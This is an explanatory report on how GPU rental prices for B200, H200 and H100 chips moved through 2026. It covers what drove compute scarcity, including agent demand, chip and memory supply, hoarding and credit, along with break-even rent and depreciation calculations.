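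In mid-June, while B200 spot rents were falling, the inference provider Baseten was facing a rent increase of about 94% on its B200s. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026) reports that Baseten's chief executive, Tuhin Srivastava, said the company's cloud providers would raise the rent when its leases came up for renewal in October. If these were one-year leases, they were signed when rents were low, which would explain part of the increase. Srivastava also said that a buyer of 1,000 GPUs now had to wait 12 to 15 months for delivery. In July, SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* still described shorter rentals as a seller's market.

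In another, far bigger June deal, Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month from late 2026 until mid-2029 for computing capacity that included roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. The price may cover much besides the GPUs, so it is a poor measure of the going rent, but Google clearly did not expect compute to be cheap and plentiful by the autumn.

### How the gloomy readings fared

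Borgeat called the H200's fall a 40% drop in the price of "the single most strategic asset in tech". BeInCrypto saw the fall as a threat to the idea that AI chips were scarce. Traders on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events, doubted that the B200 would end June above a set price. TechNews' headline presented this as a belief that rents would struggle to regain their old highs.

The bet was narrower than the headline suggested because it covered only the price at the end of the quarter. A trader could bet against the B200 in June and still expect a record price in July. CNBC, which first reported the story, has a commercial relationship with Kalshi that accounts for part of Kalshi's funding.

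B200 rents reached a record in July, so the fall in June was not the start of a glut. Armani (2026), in *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, reports that Ornn's B200 index stood at $6.17 on 17 August, down 13% from 20 July. The rent on 20 July was therefore about $7.09, which was 16% above the May peak and 68% above the low of 21 June.

The pessimists were closer to right about the H200. It rented for $4.99 on 17 August, about the same as four weeks earlier, and had not returned to $6.40. Neither the spike in May nor the speed of the fall that followed was a good guide to what an H200 was worth.

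### The autumn rise

The H100's rental price on Ornn's index was $3.28 on 7 September, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributes the rise to companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips and turned to the H100. Ornn said a standard depreciation model would show the chip losing value. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described his company's hardware as a durable, productive asset in high demand among renters.

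Burry's critics could cite the same numbers, since a chip that rents for more in its fourth year than in its third is not losing value as fast as the pessimists of 2025 expected. But the H100's rent had moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within the previous 30 days, so the 22% rise depended heavily on the choice of dates. If the $2.74 that EconoTimes reported for mid-October came from Ornn's index, the H100's rent had already lost about nine-tenths of its gain.

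The table groups the main figures by index and chip. Rents marked "about" are approximate or calculated from other figures. Only rows with the same chip, term and index can be compared to see how rents changed over time.

| Date | Chip | Rent per hour | Term | Index or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 | $4.70 to over $8 | Mixed | Cheah |
| Early 2024 | H100 | About $2.85 | Mixed | Cheah |
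| August 2024 | H100 | $1 to $2 | Days to weeks | Cheah |
| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70 | One year | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35 | One year | SemiAnalysis |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | $2.31 | Spot | Ornn, via Tunguz |
| Late April 2026 | B200 | $4.95 | Spot | Ornn, via Tunguz |
| 30 May 2026 | B200 | $6.11 | Spot | Ornn, via Miami Herald |
| 21 June 2026 | B200 | $4.22 | Spot | Ornn, via Miami Herald |
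| 20 July 2026 | B200 | About $7.09 | Spot | Ornn, via Armani |
| 17 August 2026 | B200 | $6.17 | Spot | Ornn, via Armani |
| 7 September 2026 | B200 | $6.75 | Spot | Ornn, via 정 |
| Late April 2026 | H200 | About $3.15 | Spot | Ornn, via Tunguz |
| 28 May 2026 | H200 | About $4 | Spot | Ornn, via BeInCrypto |
| 17 August 2026 | H200 | $4.99 | Spot | Ornn, via Armani |
| 7 September 2026 | H200 | $4.56 | Spot | Ornn, via 정 |
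| Early August 2026 | H100 | $2.69 | Spot | Ornn, via 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | H100 | $3.28 | Spot | Ornn, via 정 |
| 16 October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | Completed rentals | Unnamed index, via EconoTimes |

In October a16z reported, again from Ornn's data, that rents had risen since January by about 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. These figures depend heavily on the starting month. The B200 rose by 192% from early March to early September, because early March was close to its low. The H100 figure is also sensitive to the end date, because its rent moved so much within a single month.

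Even so, the difference between the two Hopper chips is too large for dates alone to explain. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and about 75% more memory. Tunguz argued in April that new models were driving up rents because they needed more memory, and expected Blackwell to benefit at the expense of older chips. The H200's rise fits the claim about memory much better than the prediction about older chips.

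## Why was compute so scarce in 2026?

Compute was scarce in 2026 mainly because demand for AI grew faster than companies could add chips and data centres. Customers who held on to GPUs they weren't using probably made the shortage worse. Tight credit hurt smaller companies, but it explains little of the rise in rents at the start of the year.

Whether companies should build more depends on which of these causes is raising rents. If users want more AI than all the installed GPUs can supply, companies should build more, and the new chips will probably earn back their full cost. Hoarding can raise rents just as much while thousands of chips sit idle, and those chips return to the market once their holders stop worrying about shortages. Tight credit can also raise rents even when there are enough chips overall, if companies that can't borrow enough to buy GPUs have to rent them instead.

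### Signs of scarcity besides rents

In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, which is only eight servers, half of the providers it asked had none available. Most providers said none of their Hopper chips were about to come off contract. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September.

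"Sold out" is weak evidence by itself, because providers rarely change their posted prices and can run out just by charging too little. The contract market is better evidence, because rents there had been rising for months and buyers still struggled to find GPUs. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) cites an April Wall Street Journal report that CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. A provider can insist on such terms only if it has plenty of customers, though one that expected rents to fall would also want longer contracts.

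Some customers renewed old H100 contracts at their original rents, in a few cases until 2028. This is a little odd, because the rents Cheah recalled from 2023 and early 2024 were well above the $2.35 SemiAnalysis reported for new one-year contracts. The renewed contracts may have been large ones that had low rents from the start. Or the customers may have paid extra because they wanted to avoid moving their work to another cluster or doubted they could find one.

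Some tenants were also subletting their GPUs, according to SemiAnalysis. Rents must have been high to make this worth the trouble, but subletting also suggests that some customers had rented more than they needed.

List prices rose too. Amazon raised the price of a server with eight H200s by 15%, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, or from $4.33 to $4.98 per GPU, according to *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market*. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Alibaba raised prices for its AI chips by 5% to 34% in April and that Tencent planned a 5% increase for May. JD Cloud, a smaller rival, promised to keep its main prices unchanged.

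The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand rental prices for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on 1 October. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*, reports that the hourly price of an H100 at Nebius rose 53%, from $2.95 in May to $4.50 after the October increase. The price of a B300 rose 56% over the same period, from $6.10 to $9.50. Nebius's managers said they could sell all of the company's 2027 capacity immediately on the terms of its latest contracts.

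Nebius had raised billions of dollars from investors that summer, so it had good reason to sound confident. The new rents applied to only a small part of its business and were high for the market, where completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 in mid-October on the index that EconoTimes reported. Still, the increase suggests Nebius had little trouble finding customers in September.

### Demand from agents, media and labs

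SemiAnalysis considers coding agents the most visible source of new demand. A coding agent is a program in which an AI model writes software through many small steps, such as reading a file, changing it and running a test. Anthropic's Claude Code is the best-known example.

Agents need much more compute than chatbots because at every step the model has to take account of everything that has happened so far. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each one adds 2,000 tokens. The model takes in 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, for a total of about 2.5 million over all 50 steps. A short question to a chatbot might need a few hundred. Providers avoid most of the repeated calculation by storing intermediate results, but those results often take up GPU memory for as long as the agent keeps working. This may partly explain why the H200, which has more memory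 than the H100, rose in price so much more.

Token counts rose very quickly. OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many models, handled 6.4 trillion tokens in the first week of January 2026 and 13 trillion in the week of 9 February. TrendForce reports a Chinese government figure of more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March, up from 100 billion in early 2024. OpenRouter's February traffic was about 1.9 trillion tokens a day, just over 1% of the Chinese figure, so it is a small sample of the world's AI use.

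These token counts are a poor measure of how many GPUs the world needs. A small model uses far less computation per token than a large one, and text that an agent rereads may be counted each time, even though the provider has stored the results of most of the computation. When the count doubles in six weeks, demand for GPUs may have grown by much less.

Revenue is better evidence, because customers paid for the work. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (current revenue scaled to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion a few months later. Even if better software had halved the compute needed for each dollar of revenue, Anthropic would have needed about 39% more compute. The leading AI supercomputers that Epoch AI studied doubled in performance every nine months, which is about 26% a quarter. Some of Anthropic's new customers may have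 come from rivals, in which case demand across the industry rose by less. But data centres take a year or more to build, so new ones could not be built in time to meet a jump of that size from one of the largest buyers of compute.

OpenAI was short of compute too. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in the report Tunguz cites that the company was "making some very tough trades" about which projects to drop. Tunguz also counts Anthropic's decision to limit its newest model to about forty organisations as a sign of scarcity, but this is weaker evidence because he says security was also a reason.

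Image and video generation probably added to demand. SemiAnalysis cites ByteDance's Seedance and Google's Nano Banana. TrendForce's article names the same two products and describes agents in nearly the same words, so its Chinese source may have been repeating SemiAnalysis. Neither estimates how many GPUs image and video generation used, and its share of the shortage is unknown.

The AI labs also competed with start-ups and smaller companies for shorter contracts, because many of the GB200 and GB300 clusters they had ordered were still under construction in early 2026. Labs and start-ups had just raised a lot of money from investors and were spending much of it on compute. Demand funded this way could shrink quickly if investors lost interest, even if the number of people using AI kept growing.

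### Chips, memory and power

Supply couldn't respond quickly because different parts of it ran short at different times. According to Nishball and colleagues, data centres were the main limit on AI computing in 2025, chip production took over by early 2026, and financing had become one of the largest obstacles by the middle of the year. At each stage, the scarcest part limited the whole supply. If a factory can make only 100 GPUs a week, for example, a new data centre or a cheaper loan won't increase its output.

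Nvidia designs its chips and pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. SemiAnalysis found that TSMC was short of capacity on N3, one of its most advanced manufacturing processes. Blackwell uses an older process, so the N3 shortage mattered more for Nvidia's next generation and for some competing chips than for the GPUs people were trying to rent in spring. SemiAnalysis also reported a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor in every Blackwell and Hopper data-centre GPU.

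*Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market* reports that Nvidia, trying to secure more parts, nearly doubled its supply commitments in a single quarter to $95.2 billion. The hyperscalers had already claimed most of the Blackwell chips due before the middle of 2026, and CoreWeave and Lambda, both large neoclouds, together received only a small single-digit percentage of production. Other buyers had to wait 12 to 18 months. The article's publisher lends money for GPU purchases, so it benefits when buyers feel they should hurry. But its estimate of the wait is close to the 12 to 15 months that Baseten's chief executive gave in June for an order of 1,000 GPUs.

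Ordinary memory became expensive as well. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices would reach about four times their year-earlier level for one common type and about five times for another. Server makers then raised prices by more than the extra cost of parts. Some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer looked profitable enough.

Servers became more expensive, but not by enough to explain the rise in rents. TrendForce cites an H200 system in China that cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025. More than a year later, after heavy use, it was worth 3 million yuan. If it has the usual eight GPUs, the increase is about $10,000 per GPU at seven yuan to the dollar, or about 23 cents an hour over five years of constant use, before interest. The one-year H100 rent rose by 65 cents an hour in five months, and the B200's spot rent rose by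 more than $2.50 an hour in about seven weeks. Expensive memory did more to raise rents by stopping some clusters from being built than by making servers more expensive.

Power was a harder problem for companies with older buildings. One GB300 rack needs around 120 kilowatts, while most older data centres supply between 5 and 15 kilowatts to each rack. A server room with 100 racks at 10 kilowatts each has enough total power for eight GB300 racks, but no single rack position supplies enough for one. The owner has to install heavier wiring and liquid cooling, and sometimes needs a bigger grid connection. Industry guides put the time from design to opening at 12 to 24 months.

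H100s are easier to house than GB300s because they draw only roughly 35 to 45 kilowatts a rack. The owner of a hall built for H100s therefore can't just replace them with GB300s, even if the newer machines do more work for the money. This helps explain why Blackwell's arrival lowered H100 rents so little.

SemiAnalysis also lists rising prices for gas turbines, fibre-optic cables and space in data centres. Large projects still ran late, as CoreWeave's did in 2025. But Nishball and colleagues think the supply of data centres had improved considerably by early 2026. Power and buildings therefore explain the shortage of 2025 better than they explain the jump in rents the following spring. They would have become the main limit again if chip production had suddenly caught up.

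### Long contracts and hoarding

Long contracts, which many people blame for the shortage, don't necessarily make the short-term market tighter. They take GPUs off that market for years, but they also reduce demand there. If a lab signs for 10,000 GPUs and keeps them all busy, the short-term market loses 10,000 GPUs and a customer who wanted 10,000. The remaining market is smaller, so its rents will swing more.

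The market becomes tighter when customers hold GPUs that they don't use. Suppose 100 start-ups each need 100 GPUs for half the year, at different times. If GPUs are easy to find, each start-up rents them only when it needs them, and the group uses about 5,000 at any one time. In a shortage, a start-up that gives up its GPUs in March may not find any in June, so it is safer to keep paying for them. If all 100 start-ups do this, they hold 10,000 GPUs to do the same amount of work, which leaves 5,000 fewer for everyone else.

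Higher rents give customers a reason to release idle GPUs, because an idle GPU costs more to keep at $4 an hour than at $2. But a customer who signed at $2 and expects to pay $5 for a replacement may prefer to keep it. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer owes the rent even if it switches the machines off, so it would have to find a subtenant to recover any of the money.

Even a small amount of hoarding can affect rents. In the earlier example of a million GPUs with 900,000 on long contracts, if customers leave 5% of their contracted GPUs idle, they hold back 45,000 chips, equal to nearly half of the 100,000 left for everybody else.

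SemiAnalysis found in spring that customers with on-demand GPUs wouldn't give them up even after prices had risen. They might have been hoarding the GPUs, or they might have had plenty of work for them. Data on how busy the rented machines were would help distinguish the two, but labs and start-ups rarely publish it.

Better evidence came in December, after rents on long contracts had started to fall. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who thought some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they needed and were quietly looking for others to rent them. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of that report, describes companies that signed long, expensive contracts to secure scarce chips and then had idle machines between training runs. One was a well-known start-up with revenue of tens of millions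 of dollars a month, so imminent failure was not its reason for offering the servers.

The brokers earn money from such deals, so they have reason to promote them. They gave no figure for the number of idle GPUs, and a start-up with spare machines in December may have been using all of them in April. Still, the motive they describe is the one you'd expect after a shortage, and SemiAnalysis had already heard of subletting in spring. Some hoarding almost certainly happened, but it probably wasn't the main cause, because customers start hoarding when they already fear a shortage. Something else had to tighten the market first.

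### Credit

Lenders affected the rental market by deciding who could buy GPUs and influencing what kind of rental contract the owners could offer.

Most lenders insisted on a long contract with a company that had a high credit rating, so a neocloud that wanted to offer one-year rentals had to borrow on its own credit. In a model by Nishball and colleagues, raising the cost of borrowing from 5.62% to 10% cuts a project's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. Most neoclouds therefore preferred five-year deals with labs and hyperscalers, and customers who wanted a GPU for a year competed for what was left. This competition could make one-year rents very high even if there were enough GPUs in total.

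Nvidia has tried to fill this gap by promising some neoclouds a minimum income on their GPUs, typically for six years. Lenders can then rely on Nvidia's credit rating while the neocloud rents to whoever it likes. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia guarantees $3.68 an hour per GPU in the first year. If the neocloud rents the GPU out for $6.75, Nvidia takes 40% of the extra $3.07, or $1.23. The neocloud gives up part of its profit in return for a loan it couldn't otherwise get.

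#### Did lenders cut loans from 80% to 50%?

The financial blog ZeroHedge carried a report that lenders had cut the share of a GPU's price they would finance from 80% to 50%. This would force companies that couldn't afford to buy GPUs to rent them instead.

If lenders cover 80% of the price of GPUs, a company has to pay only the remaining 20%, so with $100 million of its own money it can buy $500 million of GPUs, or 10,000 at an installed price of $50,000 each. If lenders cover only 50%, it can buy $200 million, or 4,000 GPUs. Cutting the loan share by 30 percentage points therefore reduces its purchases by 60%. To buy all 10,000 GPUs, it would then need $250 million of its own money.

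The known loans don't support a general cut from 80% to 50%. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026) puts CoreWeave's first big GPU loan, in 2023, at about 70% of the equipment's value. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in its December review of the year's deals, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, that a more recent $2.6 billion CoreWeave loan also covered 70% of the cost of its GPUs. SpaceX had to put in 15% first, from its own cash, for a GPU lease worth up to $51.3 billion, which suggests that investors covered most of the other 85%.

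| Deal or estimate | Date | Share financed |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's first large GPU loan (Data Gravity) | August 2023 | About 70% of equipment value |
| Typical terms (lesbarclays) | Early 2026 | 50–60% of resale value, up to 70% with strong contracts |
| Typical terms (Nishball and colleagues) | July 2026 | 70–80% of value |
| CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan (Cape Fear Advisors) | 2026 | 70% of GPU cost |
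| SpaceX's GPU lease (Cape Fear Advisors) | 2026 | About 85% |

Loans of around 50% weren't new. The newsletter article *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)* (lesbarclays, 2026) gave 50 to 60% as the normal range early in the year, rising towards 70% for borrowers with strong contracts. These are percentages of what a lender could get by selling the GPUs within one to three months, which for an H100 was $20,000 to $25,000. A new H100 cost $35,000 to $40,000, so a loan of 50 to 60% covered about 25 to 43% of the price of a new chip. An "80%" loan and a "50%" loan may differ because one is a percentage of the purchase price and the other of the resale value, or because one borrower has Meta as a customer and the other has a few start-ups.

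The way lenders calculate these loans also makes such a large cut look unlikely as a general rule. Nishball and colleagues report that banks want a project's yearly cash after costs to be at least 1.3 times its loan payments, so a project that brings in $130 million can support payments of $100 million. At the same interest rate and loan length, a cut from 80% to 50% would mean that lenders either expected 37.5% less cash or raised the ratio from 1.3 to about 2.1. If they expected less cash, it would be because they thought rents would fall a long way, which they could think even while customers were short of GPUs.

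#### Credit did tighten in the autumn

Some borrowers did face tougher terms later in the year. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reported on 1 October that banks and investors valued AI chips at less than Nvidia did. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) describes Nebius taking a 364-day loan later that month while the market for riskier company bonds was shut. In November, banks were asking for tougher terms even when a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of another Reuters report.

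Musk went further, saying on 25 October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres (Feeley, 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*). SpaceX has such revenue and competes with neoclouds in renting out GPUs, so the problem he described helps his own company. He also exaggerated. At the start of that month, Lambda, which mainly rents out GPUs, borrowed $1 billion at 6.78% to buy GPU servers (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*). Lambda did, however, have two customers with strong credit ratings.

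The customer's credit rating seems to affect a loan's interest rate more than the chip does. Data Gravity compares several CoreWeave loans secured on broadly the same hardware. CoreWeave paid 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate when the customer was a hyperscaler, and 4.5 to 5.5 points above it on loans backed by weaker or shorter contracts. A small neocloud without a highly rated customer might pay eight or nine points above the benchmark, about what CoreWeave paid in 2023.

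Projects backed by Nvidia's guarantees still need other funding. In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the guarantee for OpenAI's planned Ohio campus takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

Companies that can't get a loan may also find it hard to rent. Data Gravity gives the example of a four-year contract for 1,024 GPUs at $3.25 per GPU an hour, which costs about $117 million in total. A customer without a credit rating would have to pay 25 to 30% of that in advance, or roughly $30 million. Buying 1,024 GPUs at $50,000 each would take about $26 million of the company's own money with a 50% loan, or $10 million with an 80% loan. So a company that couldn't raise $26 million to buy the GPUs would also struggle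 to pay the deposit on a long rental. It would need a short contract, which few neoclouds wanted to offer.

#### Could tight credit have caused the shortage?

Whether tight credit raises GPU rents depends on what happens to the GPUs that a company can't finance. Suppose a start-up wants to buy 1,000 GPUs but can't get a loan. If a hyperscaler buys them and rents them to the start-up, rental supply and demand both rise by 1,000, and rents need not change much. If the hyperscaler keeps them for its own products, the start-up has to compete for GPUs already on the rental market, so rents rise. Rents also rise if the GPUs sit unsold in a warehouse, and this is the only case in which easier loans would put more GPUs to work.

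Few GPUs appear to have been sitting in warehouses in the first half of 2026, when buyers were waiting a year or more for delivery. Easier loans would mostly have changed which buyers got GPUs first. In September, the law firm Pinsent Masons similarly warned businesses not to expect a plan to lease Nvidia's chips to end the long waits.

The timing also doesn't fit tight credit as the main cause. H100 rents rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, and that March CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion on the best terms it had ever received. *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market* describes lenders adding conditions after some cryptocurrency miners and GPU companies failed. This may have made borrowing harder for smaller operators, but they buy only a small share of the world's GPUs.

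Credit may have played a larger part in keeping rents high in the autumn. But if it had been the main cause by then, unsold GPUs should have been piling up while rents kept rising. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported unsold servers at the end of November, but rents were already falling by then.

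## What must a GPU earn to pay for itself?

A B200 bought in 2026 must earn roughly $2.80 per rented hour to pay for itself if it stays useful for five years, and more than $4 if it stays useful for only three. Much of the argument about overbuilding depends on how long these chips will stay useful, which nobody yet knows.

### The rule for any rented machine

In the 1960s the economist Dale Jorgenson set out what a machine must earn to be worth owning. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, a teaching note, derives the rule from a choice between two investments. An investor can leave money in the bank, or buy a machine, rent it out for a while and then sell it. The two pay equally well when

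yearly rent = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate) − yearly rise in the machine's market price

Economists call the right-hand side the user cost of capital. Any running cost comes on top.

Suppose a GPU costs $70,000, the interest rate is 10% and the chip loses a quarter of its value each year. In the first year, the owner needs $7,000 to match the interest the money could have earned and $17,500 to make up for the lost value, or $24,500 in all. In the second year the chip is worth $52,500, so at the same rates the owner needs $18,375. An owner can therefore accept a lower rent each year without losing money, provided the early rents were high enough.

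The last term in the rule, the change in resale price, is normally a loss for computer hardware because newer machines push down the price of old ones. In 2026 it was sometimes a gain. The H200 system in China rose in price from 2.45 million to 3 million yuan, so its owner could have made more by leaving it switched off than by earning 10% interest on the purchase price. That gain was luck, and a company that counts on one when ordering new chips is betting on the price of hardware.

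### From yearly cost to hourly rent

Most contracts fix the rent for years, so it is more convenient to find the single rent that recovers everything over the chip's life:

break-even rent = (P × a + R) ÷ (8,760 × u)

P is the installed price of one GPU, R is a year's running cost, and u is utilisation, here the share of the year's 8,760 hours that customers pay for. The factor a is the share of the price that must come in each year to repay the investment with a return. It works like the payment on a mortgage:

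a = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the yearly return and n the life in years. For a 10% return over five years, a is 26.4%. This assumes that the chip is worth nothing at the end, so any resale value lowers the answer.

Some published estimates leave out the return on the money invested. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) divides a GPU's price by its hours of use and adds power and maintenance. For a $70,000 GPU rented 85% of the time for five years, that method gives a capital cost of $1.88 an hour. Including a 10% annual return raises it to $2.48. A company that charged only $1.88 plus running costs would recover its investment after five years but earn no return.

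### A B200, worked through

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the price of a system with eight B200s at $600,000, or $75,000 per GPU, excluding the building. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy, estimates that a 72-GPU rack of the closely related GB200 costs $4.5 million, or $62,500 per GPU. That estimate includes the rack's share of land, building, electrical systems and cooling. A round $70,000 for an installed B200 lies between the two.

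Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that running a rack costs $190,000 a year, more than half of it for electricity. That is about $2,640 a year per GPU, or 30 cents an hour.

If a GPU lasts five years and must earn a 10% return, its owner needs about $18,470 a year for capital. At 85% utilisation, customers pay for 7,446 hours a year, so capital costs $2.48 per rented hour. Running costs add 35 cents rather than 30, because the owner also pays them when nobody is renting the GPU. This slightly overstates the cost, since it assumes an idle GPU costs as much to run as a busy one. The break-even rent is $2.83 an hour.

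If the chip lasts only three years, capital alone costs $3.78 an hour and the break-even rent rises to $4.13. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|
| None (five years, 85% utilisation, 10% return, $70,000) | $2.83 |
| Life of three years | $4.13 |
| Life of four years | $3.32 |
| Life of six years | $2.51 |
| Utilisation of 70% | $3.44 |
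| Utilisation of 100% | $2.41 |
| Return of 6% | $2.59 |
| Return of 15.6% | $3.20 |
| Installed price of $50,000 | $2.13 |

The 15.6% is Nishball, Patel and Cheang's estimate, in *AI Value Capture* (2026), of what a typical GB300 project earns over five years. They expect neoclouds to want about the same return from Vera Rubin, which would require a rent of at least $4.92 an hour.

The break-even rent is more sensitive to how long a GPU stays in use than to the return its owner requires. Losing two years of use adds $1.30 an hour, while raising the required return from 10% to 15.6% adds 37 cents. The assumptions also compound. A cautious analyst who assumes three years of use, 70% utilisation and a 15.6% return calculates a break-even rent of $5.48 an hour, while an optimist who assumes six years, full utilisation and a 6% return calculates $1.93. If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, they would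 reach opposite conclusions about whether to buy another.

SemiAnalysis's benchmark page *NVIDIA B200* gives a lower cost of owning the chip, $1.73 an hour for a hyperscaler and $2.07 for a neocloud. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) says the benchmark's ownership costs assume a useful life of four years. With that life, a 10% return and no idle time, the formula gives $2.07 if a B200 costs about $49,000. Big buyers may well pay that little, since $600,000 is the list price of a system. If they do, $2.83 is too high for them.

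The formula also somewhat overstates the cost for companies that own their buildings. In the Bank of Italy estimate, a third of the cost is for things other than the server, and most of those should outlast several generations of chips. Writing off the whole $62,500 over five years gives a capital cost of $2.21 an hour. If that third lasts 20 years instead, and someone still wants the building after the chips are gone, the cost drops to about $1.80.

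### How fast do chips pay for themselves at 2026 rents?

Payback time is the price of a GPU divided by what it earns in a year after running costs. The B200's spot rent was $8.77 an hour on 20 October 2026, according to Tunguz's *How Large is the AI Circle?* At that rent and 85% utilisation, a $70,000 chip would pay back its price in just over 13 months. At the early March rent of $2.31, it would have taken almost five years.

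Owners who signed longer deals earn less than the spot rent. Tunguz calculates from SpaceX's filings that the company negotiated $5.27 per GPU-hour but had so far received $2.44. A B200 earning $5.27 an hour for 85% of the year would pay for itself in about 23 months, though SpaceX's payback time would differ because its GPUs are not all B200s.

Carpinelli and colleagues also arrive at a payback time of about a year, and conclude that such short paybacks largely answer the worry about short-lived chips. They used three cloud companies' list prices from October 2025, which ranged from $10.50 to $16 per GPU-hour. They couldn't measure discounts on long contracts, among other things, but doubt that these would change the result radically. The discounts look large enough to matter. Six-year GB300 contracts brought in about $4.00 per GPU-hour in 2026. At that price, the paper's $4.5 million rack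 would take nearly two years to pay for itself, even with every GPU rented all the time.

Payback times also assume that the chip starts earning immediately. A company that ordered B200s in October and waited 12 to 15 months for delivery would collect its first rent around when the simple calculation has the chip already paid off. Whether its purchase was sensible depends on rents in 2028 and after.

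### Full cost and running cost

For the B200 in this example, the full cost is $2.83 an hour and the running cost is about 30 cents. A company that expects rents to stay below $2.83 shouldn't buy another chip, but it should keep its existing chips running unless rents fall below 30 cents.

Rents could fall almost 90% below full cost before it made sense to turn a B200 off. Owners would lose money across that whole range but still keep their chips running. Chen and colleagues, using other data, similarly find that electricity and data-centre space make up less than 20% of the cost of ownership.

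In early March 2026, some B200 owners may have been losing money even with every GPU rented out. The B200's spot rent was below the five-year full cost worked out above, yet SemiAnalysis found that month that B200s were almost impossible to get. An owner who had bought at $70,000 and rented at the spot price would have kept losing money until rents doubled soon afterward.

A company can also have more GPUs than it needs even when all of them are busy. Researchers at Microsoft sorted requests to AI models by length and sent short and long ones to different machines (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026, *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*). In an hour of peak traffic, this roughly halved the number of GPUs needed for the same work, though all of them might have looked necessary before the change.

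Old chips can be worth switching off sooner than their electricity bill suggests. ARPU, a technology publication, reports that someone offered the cloud company Scaleway a couple of thousand free V100s, which are two generations older than the H100. After considering their computing power, energy use and space, Scaleway found it cheaper to buy H100s.

Cao and colleagues built a 128-GPU cluster of old V100s entirely from second-hand parts, ran it for a year and got useful speeds from a fairly large language model. The cluster would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026, less than a third of the price of one B200. But V100s use far more energy per token than newer GPUs, so the cluster made economic sense only where electricity was cheap.

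Scaleway's calculation also accounts for space and power. Suppose an old chip earns 50 cents above its running cost for each kilowatt it uses, and a new one would earn 80 cents above its full cost. A company with spare power should run both, but one with no power left in its building should replace the old chip with a new one, even though the old chip still makes money. A power shortage can therefore lead companies to retire old chips sooner, even during a chip shortage, which otherwise keeps them in use longer.

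### The argument over depreciation

Companies spread the cost of a GPU over its expected life, usually deducting an equal amount from profit each year, which accountants call straight-line depreciation. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a public dispute between investors and the companies that spread the cost over five or six years. The companies also disagree with each other. In their annual reports for 2024, Amazon said it was cutting its estimate of some servers' life from six years to five, while Meta said it was raising its own estimate to five and a half.

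Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, attacked these schedules in 2025, saying they inflated profits. Blockworks' *Friday charts* summarises his charge as accusing Nvidia's customers of deception.

A company that buys $60 billion of GPUs and spreads the cost over six years deducts $10 billion a year. If the chips last only three years, it should deduct $20 billion a year. Its profit looks $10 billion too high in each of the first three years, and it then has to deduct the remaining $30 billion for chips that no longer earn anything. If it buys more GPUs every year, the new chips keep inflating its reported profit, which hides the problem for longer.

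A depreciation schedule doesn't change the rent a data centre collects or the bills it pays, so it can't by itself make the data centre a bad investment. But it can mislead a company that relies on it when deciding what to build. A B200 that rents for $3 an hour looks profitable over a six-year life, because it breaks even at $2.51. If it lasts only three years, it breaks even at $4.13, and the rent falls $1.13 short for every hour.

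#### The case for short lives

Bitcoin-mining machines were a precedent for Burry's argument. DSHR's Blog's *Depreciation* (2025) cites an estimate that they had an economic life of 16 months, while their owners depreciated them over five years. The old machines still worked, but they couldn't compete with newer ones that used much less power.

The comparison with Bitcoin mining is weaker than it looks. Bitcoin's software pays out a set number of coins no matter how many machines compete for them, so each better machine takes income from the old ones. AI income has no fixed total, so if demand grows quickly enough, customers can use both the new chips and the old ones, as they did in 2026. The comparison would be much better if demand stopped growing.

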